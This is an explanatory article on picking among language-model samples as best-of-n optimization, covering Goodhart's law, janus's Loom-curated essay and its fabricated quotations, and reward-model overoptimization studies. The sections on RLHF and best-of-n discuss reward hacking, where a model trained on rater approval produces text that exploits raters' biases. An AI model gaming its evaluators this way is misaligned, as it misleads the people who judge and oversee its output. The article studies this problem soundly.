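# Human selection of language model outputs and Goodhart's law

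## Why picking among samples is a form of optimization

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction. The program chooses each word partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. People take advantage of this by regenerating an answer, or by asking for ten opening paragraphs and using the one they like. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side so the user can pick the better one. Each of these texts is a sample, and a person who reads several samples and keeps one or more is a curator.

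Curating samples is often sensible, but a curator can usually judge a text only by how good it looks to them. A text can look good because it is accurate, or because it is surprising, eloquent or apparently deep. A curator who favors eloquence may be more satisfied with the text they pick than with a random draw, even though it is less reliable.

### Where the samples come from

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Each later prediction depends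 on the tokens already drawn, so two runs on the same prompt soon have little in common. The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. At low temperature the most likely tokens take nearly all the probability, and at high temperature the unlikely ones are drawn more often. If the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt always gives the same text, and a curator has no alternatives to choose from.

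How much the samples differ also depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a question as it would any other passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

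Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a text by how much people would like it. They then gradually adjust the language model to produce text that scores highly.

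For a curator, the most obvious effect of tuning is a loss of variety. When asked the same question ten times, a tuned model gives many near-identical answers, which leaves the curator little to select from, while a base model's answers vary more. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) centres on this contrast. A less visible effect is that a tuned model has already been through a great deal of selection for human approval before it reaches the curator, whereas nobody's approval shaped the base model's habits.

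### A curator as a best-of-n procedure

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes best-of-n, an automated form of curation that draws n independent samples, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The score normally comes from a reward model, but a person can do the same job. A curator who reads ten samples and keeps the one they judge best is running best-of-10, with their own judgment as the score. They don't need to write down any numbers, because the procedure uses the scores only to find the top sample.

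Picking among samples is optimization in an ordinary sense, because it applies a criterion to a set of candidates and keeps the one that does best. This changes which text gets through but not the language model, a point that Lambert stresses about best-of-n in general. Someone who reads a single sample has a one in ten chance of seeing something from the most impressive tenth of what the model would write, while someone who reads ten has about a two in three chance and will keep it if it turns up. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly the picking departs from taking a sample at random, grows with the number of samples, n.

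In practice, curators don't follow the procedure exactly. They may stop early when they see an output they like, or discard a whole batch and ask for another, which doubles n even if they forget the first batch. Some build a long text by choosing one paragraph at a time, so the effects of selection accumulate. They are still optimizing, but it is hard to tell afterwards how much optimization they applied.

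### Target, proxy and Goodhart's law

The target is what the curator wants, here mostly accuracy, and the proxy is what they select on, here how good the text looks. Someone who asks for a short history of a treaty wants the dates and signatories to be right, but picks the version that sounds like a historian wrote it. When the curator can check directly, by running a program or adding up a column, the proxy and target are nearly the same, and picking is about as safe as it seems. When they can't, their own judgment is a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) raises the same problem about the people whose comparisons train reward models, who may choose options that only appear to match what they intend.

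The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known later wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the measure people aim at, called the proxy above. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stood for once people select on it.

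Breeding supermarket tomatoes for colour made colour a worse guide to taste. Shoppers look for an even scarlet, according to Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes*, which is reasonable because red indicates ripeness. Sometime before 1930, a grower noticed a mutant plant whose fruit reddened evenly, without the usual green shoulders. An agricultural station in Fargo, North Dakota, released a variety with the trait in 1930, according to WGBH's *How the taste of tomatoes went bad and kept on going* (2012), and the trait then spread through the industry. Breeders wanted fruit that growers could harvest at the same time, UC Davis explains, and the loss of sugar was an accident. The gene behind the green shoulders also raises the fruit's capacity for photosynthesis, and therefore its sugar, so the tomato that looks best on the shelf tends to be less sweet.

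### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus some error, so picking the highest proxy value tends to pick a large error too. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the proxy by means other than improving the target. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with aims of its own makes the outcomes it prefers score well on the proxy.

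*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post they build on, illustrates all four types with basketball, where height correlates with skill. A random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter (regressional). Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who plays basketball to grow taller has the causation backwards (causal). Aspiring players who know that scouts want tall players may lie about their height (adversarial).

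Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal Goodhart, even if the curator has no effect on the model. Regressional Goodhart occurs because some texts look better than they are through a lucky turn of phrase, and picking the best-looking samples favors them. Extremal Goodhart occurs when there are enough samples for the curator to find texts unlike those that taught them to recognize good work, such as prose so confident that its confidence no longer indicates knowledge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, similarly explains that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard leads to atypical ones.

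Causal Goodhart does not arise as long as the curator only chooses among existing texts, but it does when they edit a draft to sound more confident or prompt for an authoritative tone. Authors apply the labels slightly differently. Gao and colleagues count it as causal when a reward model favours long answers because length correlates with informativeness, though they expect the effect to behave much like regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that a worse case of regressional Goodhart, since nobody intervened.

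Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that has adapted to the picker, and a base model has not. Its training text includes plenty that people wrote to impress or persuade, which can mislead a curator, but its training did not depend on what curators kept. RLHF comes much closer, because it trains the model to write text that raters approve of, and those raters probably share many of the curator's weaknesses. Whether this counts as adversarial depends on how much agency the term requires. Gao and colleagues reserve it for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, which they did not expect of the models they studied in 2022. But the problem can arise without any intention to manipulate. If raters reliably overrate confident answers, training produces confident answers, and a curator with the same bias then picks among texts that already fit their errors in judgment.

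*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes this scheme, arguing that the adversarial class is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional class hardly seems to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some force, because a proxy that merely overrates the selected output has not collapsed. The regressional class still belongs in this account, because a curator whose proxy is even slightly off will run into this effect.

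### What selection does to accuracy

Selection can help less than it seems to, when the picked sample is better than average by a smaller margin than appears. This is overstatement, and Khalaf and colleagues liken it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth. Selection can also help up to a point, after which further selection on the proxy makes the target worse, which is overoptimization. It can harm from the start if better-looking samples tend to be less accurate even among ordinary samples. In theory, accuracy can also fall and later recover, but a person who reads ten samples may well see only the fall.

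If the errors are well behaved, regressional Goodhart alone only makes the score overstate quality. Gao and colleagues prove this for a target and an independent error that are both normally distributed: expected quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score does. This result depends heavily on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers.

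Under overstatement, the curator should still take the best-looking sample, but trust its apparent quality less or check it in a way that doesn't depend on the first impression. Under overoptimization, the curator should read fewer samples. If selection does harm from the start, the curator would do better to accept the first sample.

Suppose someone asks a model why summer is warmer than winter and gets five answers. Two are correct and plainly written, and explain that the Earth's axis is tilted. The other three are wrong. One of these is beautifully written but claims that the Earth moves closer to the Sun each summer, when it is actually farthest from the Sun in early July. An answer picked at random is right 40% of the time. Now suppose a curator reads some of the five in random order and keeps the one that looks best. The table gives the chance that the kept answer is correct for three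 different curators.

| How the curator ranks the answers | 1 read | 2 read | 3 read | 4 read | 5 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely wrong answer just behind the better correct one three times in four, otherwise first | 40% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 65% | 75% |
| Lovely wrong answer first, then both correct ones | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Lovely wrong answer first, another wrong one second, then both correct ones | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

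In the top row, the curator gains a lot by reading every sample, but one time in four still picks the answer with the traveller by the fire and believes it is the best, which is an example of overstatement. In the middle row, two samples are better than one because the correct answers look better than the two clumsy wrong ones, but a curator who reads all five always sees the lovely answer and picks it. In the bottom row, the curator would have done better to stop at one sample.

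*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The table shows a small example of that contest. With two samples, the result depends on whether a right answer usually looks better than a wrong one. With many samples, the averages matter less and the extremes decide the result. If wrong answers vary more than right ones in how good they look, a wrong one will eventually come out on top, even if right answers look better on average. Wrong answers don't necessarily vary more, but there is some reason to worry that they do in prose, since a correct answer has to fit the facts while a wrong one can contain whatever reads best.

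## An essay picked from a base model's samples

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Language Ex Machina" on LessWrong, an online forum where members often write about AI. Nearly all of the essay's words came from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects their forum comments, janus identifies it as the GPT-3.5 base model. Apart from occasional small edits, janus shaped the essay by choosing which samples to keep. They explained what they were selecting for, and readers argued publicly about whether the result meant anything.

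janus gave the model one heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", followed by the symbol that starts a quotation in the forum's formatting. A base model continues a document in a plausible way, so the essay opens with a quotation, and so do most of its later sections. It goes on to compare ordinary language to a program that runs in the reader's head, and then describes an imaginary language model called Echo. In the middle sections, drawing a word resembles a measurement in quantum physics, because it wipes out all the other words that could have come next. After that the text comes apart. Unfinished notes appear, an "analyst" starts to comment on the machine's output, and an appendix retells the story of the Tower of Babel.

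Some of this is correct. Echo writes by drawing one probable word after another, which fairly describes how code-davinci-002 produced the passage. Other sentences are written with the same assurance but appear to be made up, such as one about the ancient Greeks training a goose to peck at tokens that stood for numbers.

### How picks add up in Loom

janus works in Loom, an interface they built after getting direct access to GPT-3. The user supplies some text, and Loom draws several samples that each continue it by a sentence or a paragraph. The user keeps one, which becomes part of the prompt for the next round. Loom saves the rejected samples too, as branches of a tree, so the user can go back and grow a different one. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, treat a language model as a generator of many branching worlds, and developed and tested a GPT-3 writing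 interface based on that idea.

Janus says they usually draw fewer than five samples at a time, though sometimes a hundred or more, and seldom let the model write more than a paragraph between picks. Their largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

Ordinary best-of-n involves one choice among finished texts, whereas the choices in Loom compound. Suppose an essay has 40 paragraphs and the curator draws five samples for each. The curator reads 200 paragraphs and selects one of 5⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A one-shot curator who read the same amount could compare five complete essays.

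Suppose, for simplicity, that each paragraph has a score for how good it looks, and that these scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of five paragraphs scores 1.16 above the mean on average, so an essay picked paragraph by paragraph also averages 1.16 above the mean. Whole essays vary much less than paragraphs because good and bad paragraphs cancel out. The average score of a 40-paragraph essay has a standard deviation of 1/√40, or about 0.16, so the best of five finished essays scores only 0.18 above the mean on average. Without selection, the model would write an essay that looks as good as the one from Loom about once in ten trillion tries.

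The ten trillion figure is not literal, because real paragraphs depend on each other. But a curator who never compares more than five short texts at a time can still reach an essay that the model would practically never write unaided, which is where extremal Goodhart becomes a concern. The curator also overestimates the essay's quality by more. If half of the variation in how good essays look comes from quality and half from luck, the one-shot essay looks 0.18 better than average and is 0.09 better, while the Loom essay looks 1.16 better and is 0.58 better. The Loom essay is much better, but its curator overestimates it by 0.58, compared with 0.09 for the one-shot essay.

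Each pick also changes the samples that come later. A base model given a document full of invented quotations will tend to supply more of them, and a curator who keeps one oracular paragraph will get more oracular paragraphs to choose from. janus said that letting in senseless text would harm everything generated after it. Choosing a paragraph in Loom therefore introduces some causal Goodhart even if the curator writes nothing, whereas ordinary best-of-n selection leaves the pool of samples unchanged. Fiction can tolerate much of this drift because readers may take an odd turn as intentional. A single false statement does more damage in a scientific paper, since the model then has a bad paper to continue.

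Software can also pick samples, ranking them by their probability under the model. The essayist gwern, in a reply to janus, recalled that automatic best-of sampling had improved the GPT-3 base models a lot. This ranking favours text that is typical of the model. Someone who uses Loom to look for revelations probably chooses less typical text.

### What janus was picking for

In the introduction, janus writes that they would continue only from text that made some kind of sense and was "revelatory in some dimension". They also had a rough destination in mind, a set of ideas they had never seen in writing but believed to be coherent. When a reader later remarked on how much the human had contributed, janus agreed and said that most of the ideas were their own, or too much like their own for coincidence, although they had never told the model about them. The ideas had entered the essay through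 janus's choices among the samples. This is impressive steering, but it also means that agreement between the essay and janus's views is no evidence for those views.

The word "revelatory" suggests surprise. A claim surprises people when they would have thought it unlikely, so if their expectations are any good, surprising claims are false more often than unsurprising ones. A new way of looking at a familiar fact can also surprise people, without being any less likely to be true. Both kinds of text pass janus's test.

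It would be unfair to judge the essay by a standard of accuracy that janus never set for it. They told readers that it was curated model output, that some statements describe a fictional world similar to ours, and that most of the links lead nowhere. They put these warnings behind a spoiler notice and advised anyone who dislikes confusion to read them first. The generated text also includes a disclaimer that its statements are not necessarily true, which janus repeats in the introduction as the author's own words. Goodhart's law only applies relative to a target, and if the target was a strange and fertile piece of writing, a fake quotation is part of the work.

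janus also got an idea out of it. The comparison between drawing words and quantum measurement was new to them, and they later came across the same notion in *Programming the Universe*, a book by the physicist Seth Lloyd. That is better evidence for the idea than any feeling of revelation, because Lloyd arrived at it without the essay. Even so, one admiring reader complained that this part of the essay mixes up quantum uncertainty with the ordinary kind.

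### Where the quotations come from

The essay wrongly attributes the line "All that is real is reasonable, and all that is reasonable is real" to Georg Cantor, the mathematician who founded set theory. The line closely matches one by the philosopher Hegel, who wrote in the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* that what is rational is actual and what is actual is rational.

The quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman warns against seeing nature as a system of boxes, and its citation is a stranger mixture of real sources. The stated source is "Reply to Criticisms", Appendix F to *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, a collection of anecdotes that has no Appendix F. Feynman did write a well-known Appendix F, on the reliability of the space shuttle, for the official report on the *Challenger* disaster. An essay by Albert Einstein circulates under the title "Reply to Criticisms".

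The essay's error about Borges is harder to catch. The essay cites his tale of a map as large as the empire it depicts, and much of the wording comes from that tale, "On Exactitude in Science". But the essay's mapmaker comes from Uqbar, an imaginary country in a different Borges story. The quotation that janus put in the introduction, about the shortest path between two real truths passing through the imaginary, is genuine. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote it in a book on invention in mathematics.

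When one reader reached the Feynman quotation, they became virtually certain that a machine had written the essay, because the quotation was less coherent than they expected of Feynman. The same reader admitted to not knowing the earlier authors well enough to judge the quotations under their names. Readers can recognize a fake by its appearance only if they already know the real thing. To everyone else, a famous name, a plausible title and an appendix letter suggest a careful writer, so selecting essays by appearance does nothing to remove fakes and may well favor them. Looking up the references would have caught all three in minutes, but that means checking the essay rather than judging its appearance.

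### The worry about ideas that only look good

janus had already discussed this problem in 2022, in a reply to a comment on "Simulators", their essay arguing that a base model is best understood as a simulator of whatever its text describes. They hoped to use such models to speed up research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The commenter imagined a tool that makes work ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to solutions. If the two kinds of work were equally common before, the useful share of the output falls from a half to a sixth. The total amount of useful work still doubles, so the tool helps anyone who can tell the two apart. Someone who can't will see rapid progress in the wrong places and take it as a reason to continue there.

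janus called such concerns extremely valid and said that any measure of good research would be a proxy open to Goodhart's law. An idea can look good, they wrote, because it feels meaningful or makes people less confused, because experts or forum voters like it, or because it leads to more ideas. It can also look good because someone has proved it, tested it in an experiment, or reached it independently. These signs differ a great deal in how well they survive selection. A fluent model can produce the feeling of meaning at almost no cost, while a successful experiment is much harder to come by without a correct idea behind it. janus asked how researchers could avoid putting too much optimization pressure on looks, and advised them to discount fluency, since anyone with an AI assistant can now write quickly and smoothly.

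Their other suggestion was to use the model to extend one's own thinking instead of handing the thinking over. A Loom user sees the alternatives at every step and makes each choice, so they know far more about how a text came to be than someone who receives a finished answer, and they have more chances to notice that something has gone wrong. janus added that this does not solve the Goodhart problem, because a person may feel that the tool is improving their thinking while they get nothing done. Selection also compounds. Choosing at 40 steps gives the curator 40 chances to catch a mistake, but it also selects 40 times for whatever the curator happens to like. It probably matters most whether the curator checks something at each step or only reacts.

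janus thought RLHF was riskier than this, and planned to use it only for comparison. Developers build a reward model, they argued, so that they can optimize against it without limit, which nobody can do with direct human judgments. A curator's patience runs out after some number of paragraphs. A reward model can go on scoring texts indefinitely, including texts so odd that any person would reject them, and Gao and colleagues have measured how its scores then part from quality. It also adds its own errors to those of the people it imitates. janus preferred to collect examples of good ways of working and to have people supervise the process, with less direct pressure on the result.

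The argument is sound about the amount of pressure, although compounding narrows the gap more than one would expect from the small number of samples on the screen. However, a reward model learns from many people's comparisons, so some of their individual quirks cancel out, whereas in a Loom text one person's quirks affect every paragraph. janus wrote that their own method also relies on human judgment and calls for the same wariness. Another commenter thought the whole problem was milder because checking a solution is easier than finding one, which is more plausible for a proof than for an essay about language.

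### Whether nonsense can feel profound

Several people told janus that "Language Ex Machina" was one of the most profound things they had ever read. janus took this as a sign that the essay had real content, because they doubted that nonsense could affect several intelligent people this way. janus added that readers who don't give the essay the benefit of the doubt will be unable to follow it. The commenter Richard_Kennaway replied that intelligent people have a history of believing crazy things. After finding the fake links and the fake Feynman, Kennaway saw no reason to believe anything else in the essay and thought it no more meaningful than a Rorschach blot.

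Psychologists have tested something close to janus's assumption. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that randomly combine vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 280 university students rated ten of these from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave the sentences an average of 3 or more, and only about 18% gave them an average below 2. Since nonsense can seem profound to many educated people, several enthusiastic readers are weak evidence that a text means something, especially when many people have read it and the enthusiasts are the ones who write to its author.

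However, the students came nowhere near calling any of the sentences the most profound thing they had ever read. They judged isolated lines assembled by software, while janus's readers had a long essay that contains correct passages and that a person had searched for sense. In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (2016), Craig Dalton raised an objection that janus might share, that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence nobody meant. That may well be true, but the insight then comes from the reader and gives no reason to believe the sentences around it.

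Pennycook and colleagues also found that people who did better on tests of reflective reasoning tended to rate the random sentences as less profound. The pattern was weaker for conventional aphorisms, so these people weren't simply rating everything lower. A practised curator may therefore be much harder to fool than an average student, and janus had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3. But what a curator learns from practice depends on the feedback. A Loom user finds out within seconds whether a passage leads to interesting continuations, but can go months without finding out whether its claims about ancient Greece are true.

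In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested whether a feeling of insight makes statements seem truer. They asked 300 people to rate how true various statements were. Some statements came with an anagram to solve, which was meant to set off a small "aha" moment. People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha", at about 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Solving the anagram gave them no evidence for the statement, since unscrambling "lithium" in a sentence about the lightest metal only shows how the word is spelled.

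An obscure essay may have a similar effect on a willing reader. Each difficult sentence is a small puzzle, and the pleasure of finding a possible meaning could make that meaning feel true. If so, janus's advice to read receptively would make the feeling more common without making it more reliable. Laukkonen and colleagues did not test this, since their statements were short and the insight came from the anagram, not from the statement's meaning. The feeling is not worthless, since other research on problem solving has found that answers which arrive with an "aha" are usually correct.

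A curator reads many samples and keeps the ones that click. Even if a click is usually a good sign in a person's own thinking, where it tends to follow real work on a problem, reading many samples creates many chances for a click that comes from rhythm, a famous name or a half-solved puzzle. Neither experiment had people choose among samples, so neither measured how much accuracy a curator loses this way, or whether an experienced one loses any.

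The loss must also depend on the model. After their first substantial session with the base version of GPT-4, janus reported that often all four samples were technically correct and insightful. They also found it harder to change the direction of that model's writing by keeping a passage that conflicted with the rest of the text. When every sample is sound, a curator loses very little by keeping the most thrilling one.

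## Reward models that pick the best of n samples

A curator can lose more when the samples vary in quality, and the loss should depend on how many samples they read. Measuring this with people is slow and expensive, because someone has to read every sample and someone else has to establish how good each one is. If a reward model picks instead, researchers can raise n to tens of thousands and measure the quality of the picked sample throughout. Their results are the closest thing to a benchmark for human selection.

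### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the experiment affordable by replacing human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always winning. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies learn about the gold model from comparisons alone, as an ordinary reward model learns about people.

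A language model generated n answers to each prompt, a proxy scored them, and the gold model scored the answer with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the chosen answer's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

The paper's appendix shows the answers chosen for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single sample, the answer is a ramble about mussels. With ten samples, a small proxy picks the right answer, "A sponge". With 30 it picks something used for stirring liquids, with 100 a tornado, with 3,000 a bore hole and with 30,000 a pothole. The proxy score rises at every change. Results for one riddle are much noisier than the average over many prompts, but this one also shows a weakness in the method. The gold model, which is the experiment's standard of quality, scored the pothole at 0.55 and the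 sponge at 0.48, so it rated a wrong answer as the best.

### Selection pressure in nats

The number of samples is an awkward measure of selection pressure, since going from 1 sample to 10 changes the outcome far more than going from 1,001 to 1,010. Gao and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the picked outputs depart from what the model would ordinarily write and has a simple formula for best-of-n.

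Give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score below it. A random sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so picking makes an output of rank u more common by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the picked outputs, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

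log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post on best-of-n sampling, compares the method to drawing samples until one falls in a chosen group, for which the divergence is minus the logarithm of the group's share of all outputs. For each n, best-of-n sampling therefore diverges from the model as much as a random pick from some top fraction of its outputs would.

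| Samples (n) | Divergence in nats | Same divergence as a random pick from the |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | top 82% |
| 5 | 0.8 | top 45% |
| 10 | 1.4 | top 25% |
| 64 | 3.2 | top 4% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | top 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | top 1 in 22,000 |

The formula depends only on n, so a person who picks the best of ten samples applies the same selection pressure as a reward model that does so. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If a tuned model keeps repeating itself, selection changes its output less, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as an upper limit.

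Researchers can estimate the expected gold score of best-of-n for many values of n from one large pool of samples. They sort the pool by proxy score and calculate how often each sample would be picked if n were drawn at random. For example, a pool of five has ten possible pairs. The top sample is picked from four of them, the next from three, then two, one and none. Weighting the gold scores by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, adding them and dividing by ten gives the estimate for best-of-two.

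### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the divergence, and let R be the gold score of the picked answer minus that of an average answer. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further selection works against it. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, and its predictions remained accurate.

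The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence, so the decline is slow when measured in samples. Gao and colleagues plot the curves for each proxy but don't list the n at which each one peaks. Bigger proxies have a smaller β, which for a given α moves the peak to a larger n. As an illustration, if β were a third of α, the gold score would peak at about 25 samples. At a quarter it would peak at about 150, at a fifth at about 1,400, and at a sixth at about 22,000. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore postpone the decline until n is about ten times larger.

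The two terms also match two of the mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, which only slows the rise when errors are well behaved. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. When Gao posted the paper on a forum, one reader doubted that the effects separate neatly. Gao replied that part of regressional Goodhart does separate cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

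Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model's answers were better to begin with and gained less from picking. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, so picking among a better model's samples is no riskier.

OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could usually reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses many more nats than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. OpenAI also found that best-of-4 was enough to make people clearly prefer the answers of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web.

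Weaker judges fail much sooner. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured accuracy on problems with known answers instead of using another model's score as the target. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and an ordinary reward model picked one. On school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% by 512 samples. On hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Picking an answer at random would have scored higher than 1.7%, unless the language model was almost never right. Because 512 samples amount to only 5.2 nats, no particular number of nats is safe for every judge.

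### How much the judge has learned

The quality of a proxy depends partly on how many comparisons it learned from. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, but they found no simple law for the effect of data. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports results for proxies trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 entries, whose rankings had correlations of only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 with the gold model's. With each proxy, choosing among more samples helped up to some point and then hurt.

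In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that two ceilings limit how much selecting the best answer can improve quality. If the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection that shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of K nats cannot raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), however good the judge. For best-of-five, this ceiling is 1.27σ, and a perfect judge would gain 1.16σ.

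The second ceiling comes from the judge's data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about any others in their model. If only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt, the judge knows something about roughly 2pM relevant answers, and even the best of these will beat the average by only so much. Together the ceilings give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

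Apart from constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the selection pressure and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable judge can come close to this limit when both quantities are large. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

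To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users typed into a public chatbot comparison site. Another model wrote 600 answers to each, and the proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then let each proxy pick from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

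For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Across ten combinations of proxy size, selection method and labelling noise, the square-root curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The evidence for this exact form is limited, however, because plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted better by a statistically clear margin only for the larger proxies with clean labels. Even so, returns to data almost certainly diminish sharply in this experiment.

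A person who reads five samples applies little selection pressure, and this limits the possible gain once about one past comparison bears on the prompt. If none does, the formula allows no gain. A curator's total experience may therefore matter less than whether any of it is relevant to the question at hand.

### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Gold scores vary by degree, but many questions have answers that are either right or wrong. For these questions, Yano and colleagues work out how the highest-reward right answer compares with the highest-reward wrong answer as n changes.

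The effect of choosing between two samples can be calculated exactly from p, the chance that a single answer is right, and q, the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. If both samples are right, or both wrong, the choice doesn't affect accuracy. If they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), the reward model picks the right one with probability q. Choosing between two samples instead of taking one therefore changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below.

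With very many samples, the highest score will probably come from the group whose scores spread more widely, at least if both groups follow normal curves. The averages matter only when the spreads are equal. Yano and colleagues combine the start and the end into four patterns. They also measured how often each condition held on problems for which a model had written 10,000 answers each. The last column follows from their figures.

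| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises throughout | 18% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then recovers | 1% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls throughout | 10% |

The rise-and-fall pattern is by far the most common. In a separate comparison of six reward models on three sets of answers, right answers always had the higher average score, and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores in 16 of the 18 combinations. The difference in spread was usually smaller for answers from Pythia, a base model, than for answers from a tuned Llama 3 model. That may be good news for people who curate base model outputs, though the Pythia result comes from one dataset.

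To estimate when the fall sets in, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the highest of n draws from a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for the right answers (c) and the wrong ones (w) gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so n* is exp(2), or about 7. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* becomes exp(8), or about 3,000.

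The crossover is a rough scale, not the number of samples at which accuracy peaks. For a model that is right half the time, accuracy in these two cases is approximately as follows.

| Spread of wrong answers | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (crossover near 7) | 50% | 61% | 65% | 56% | 45% | 12% |
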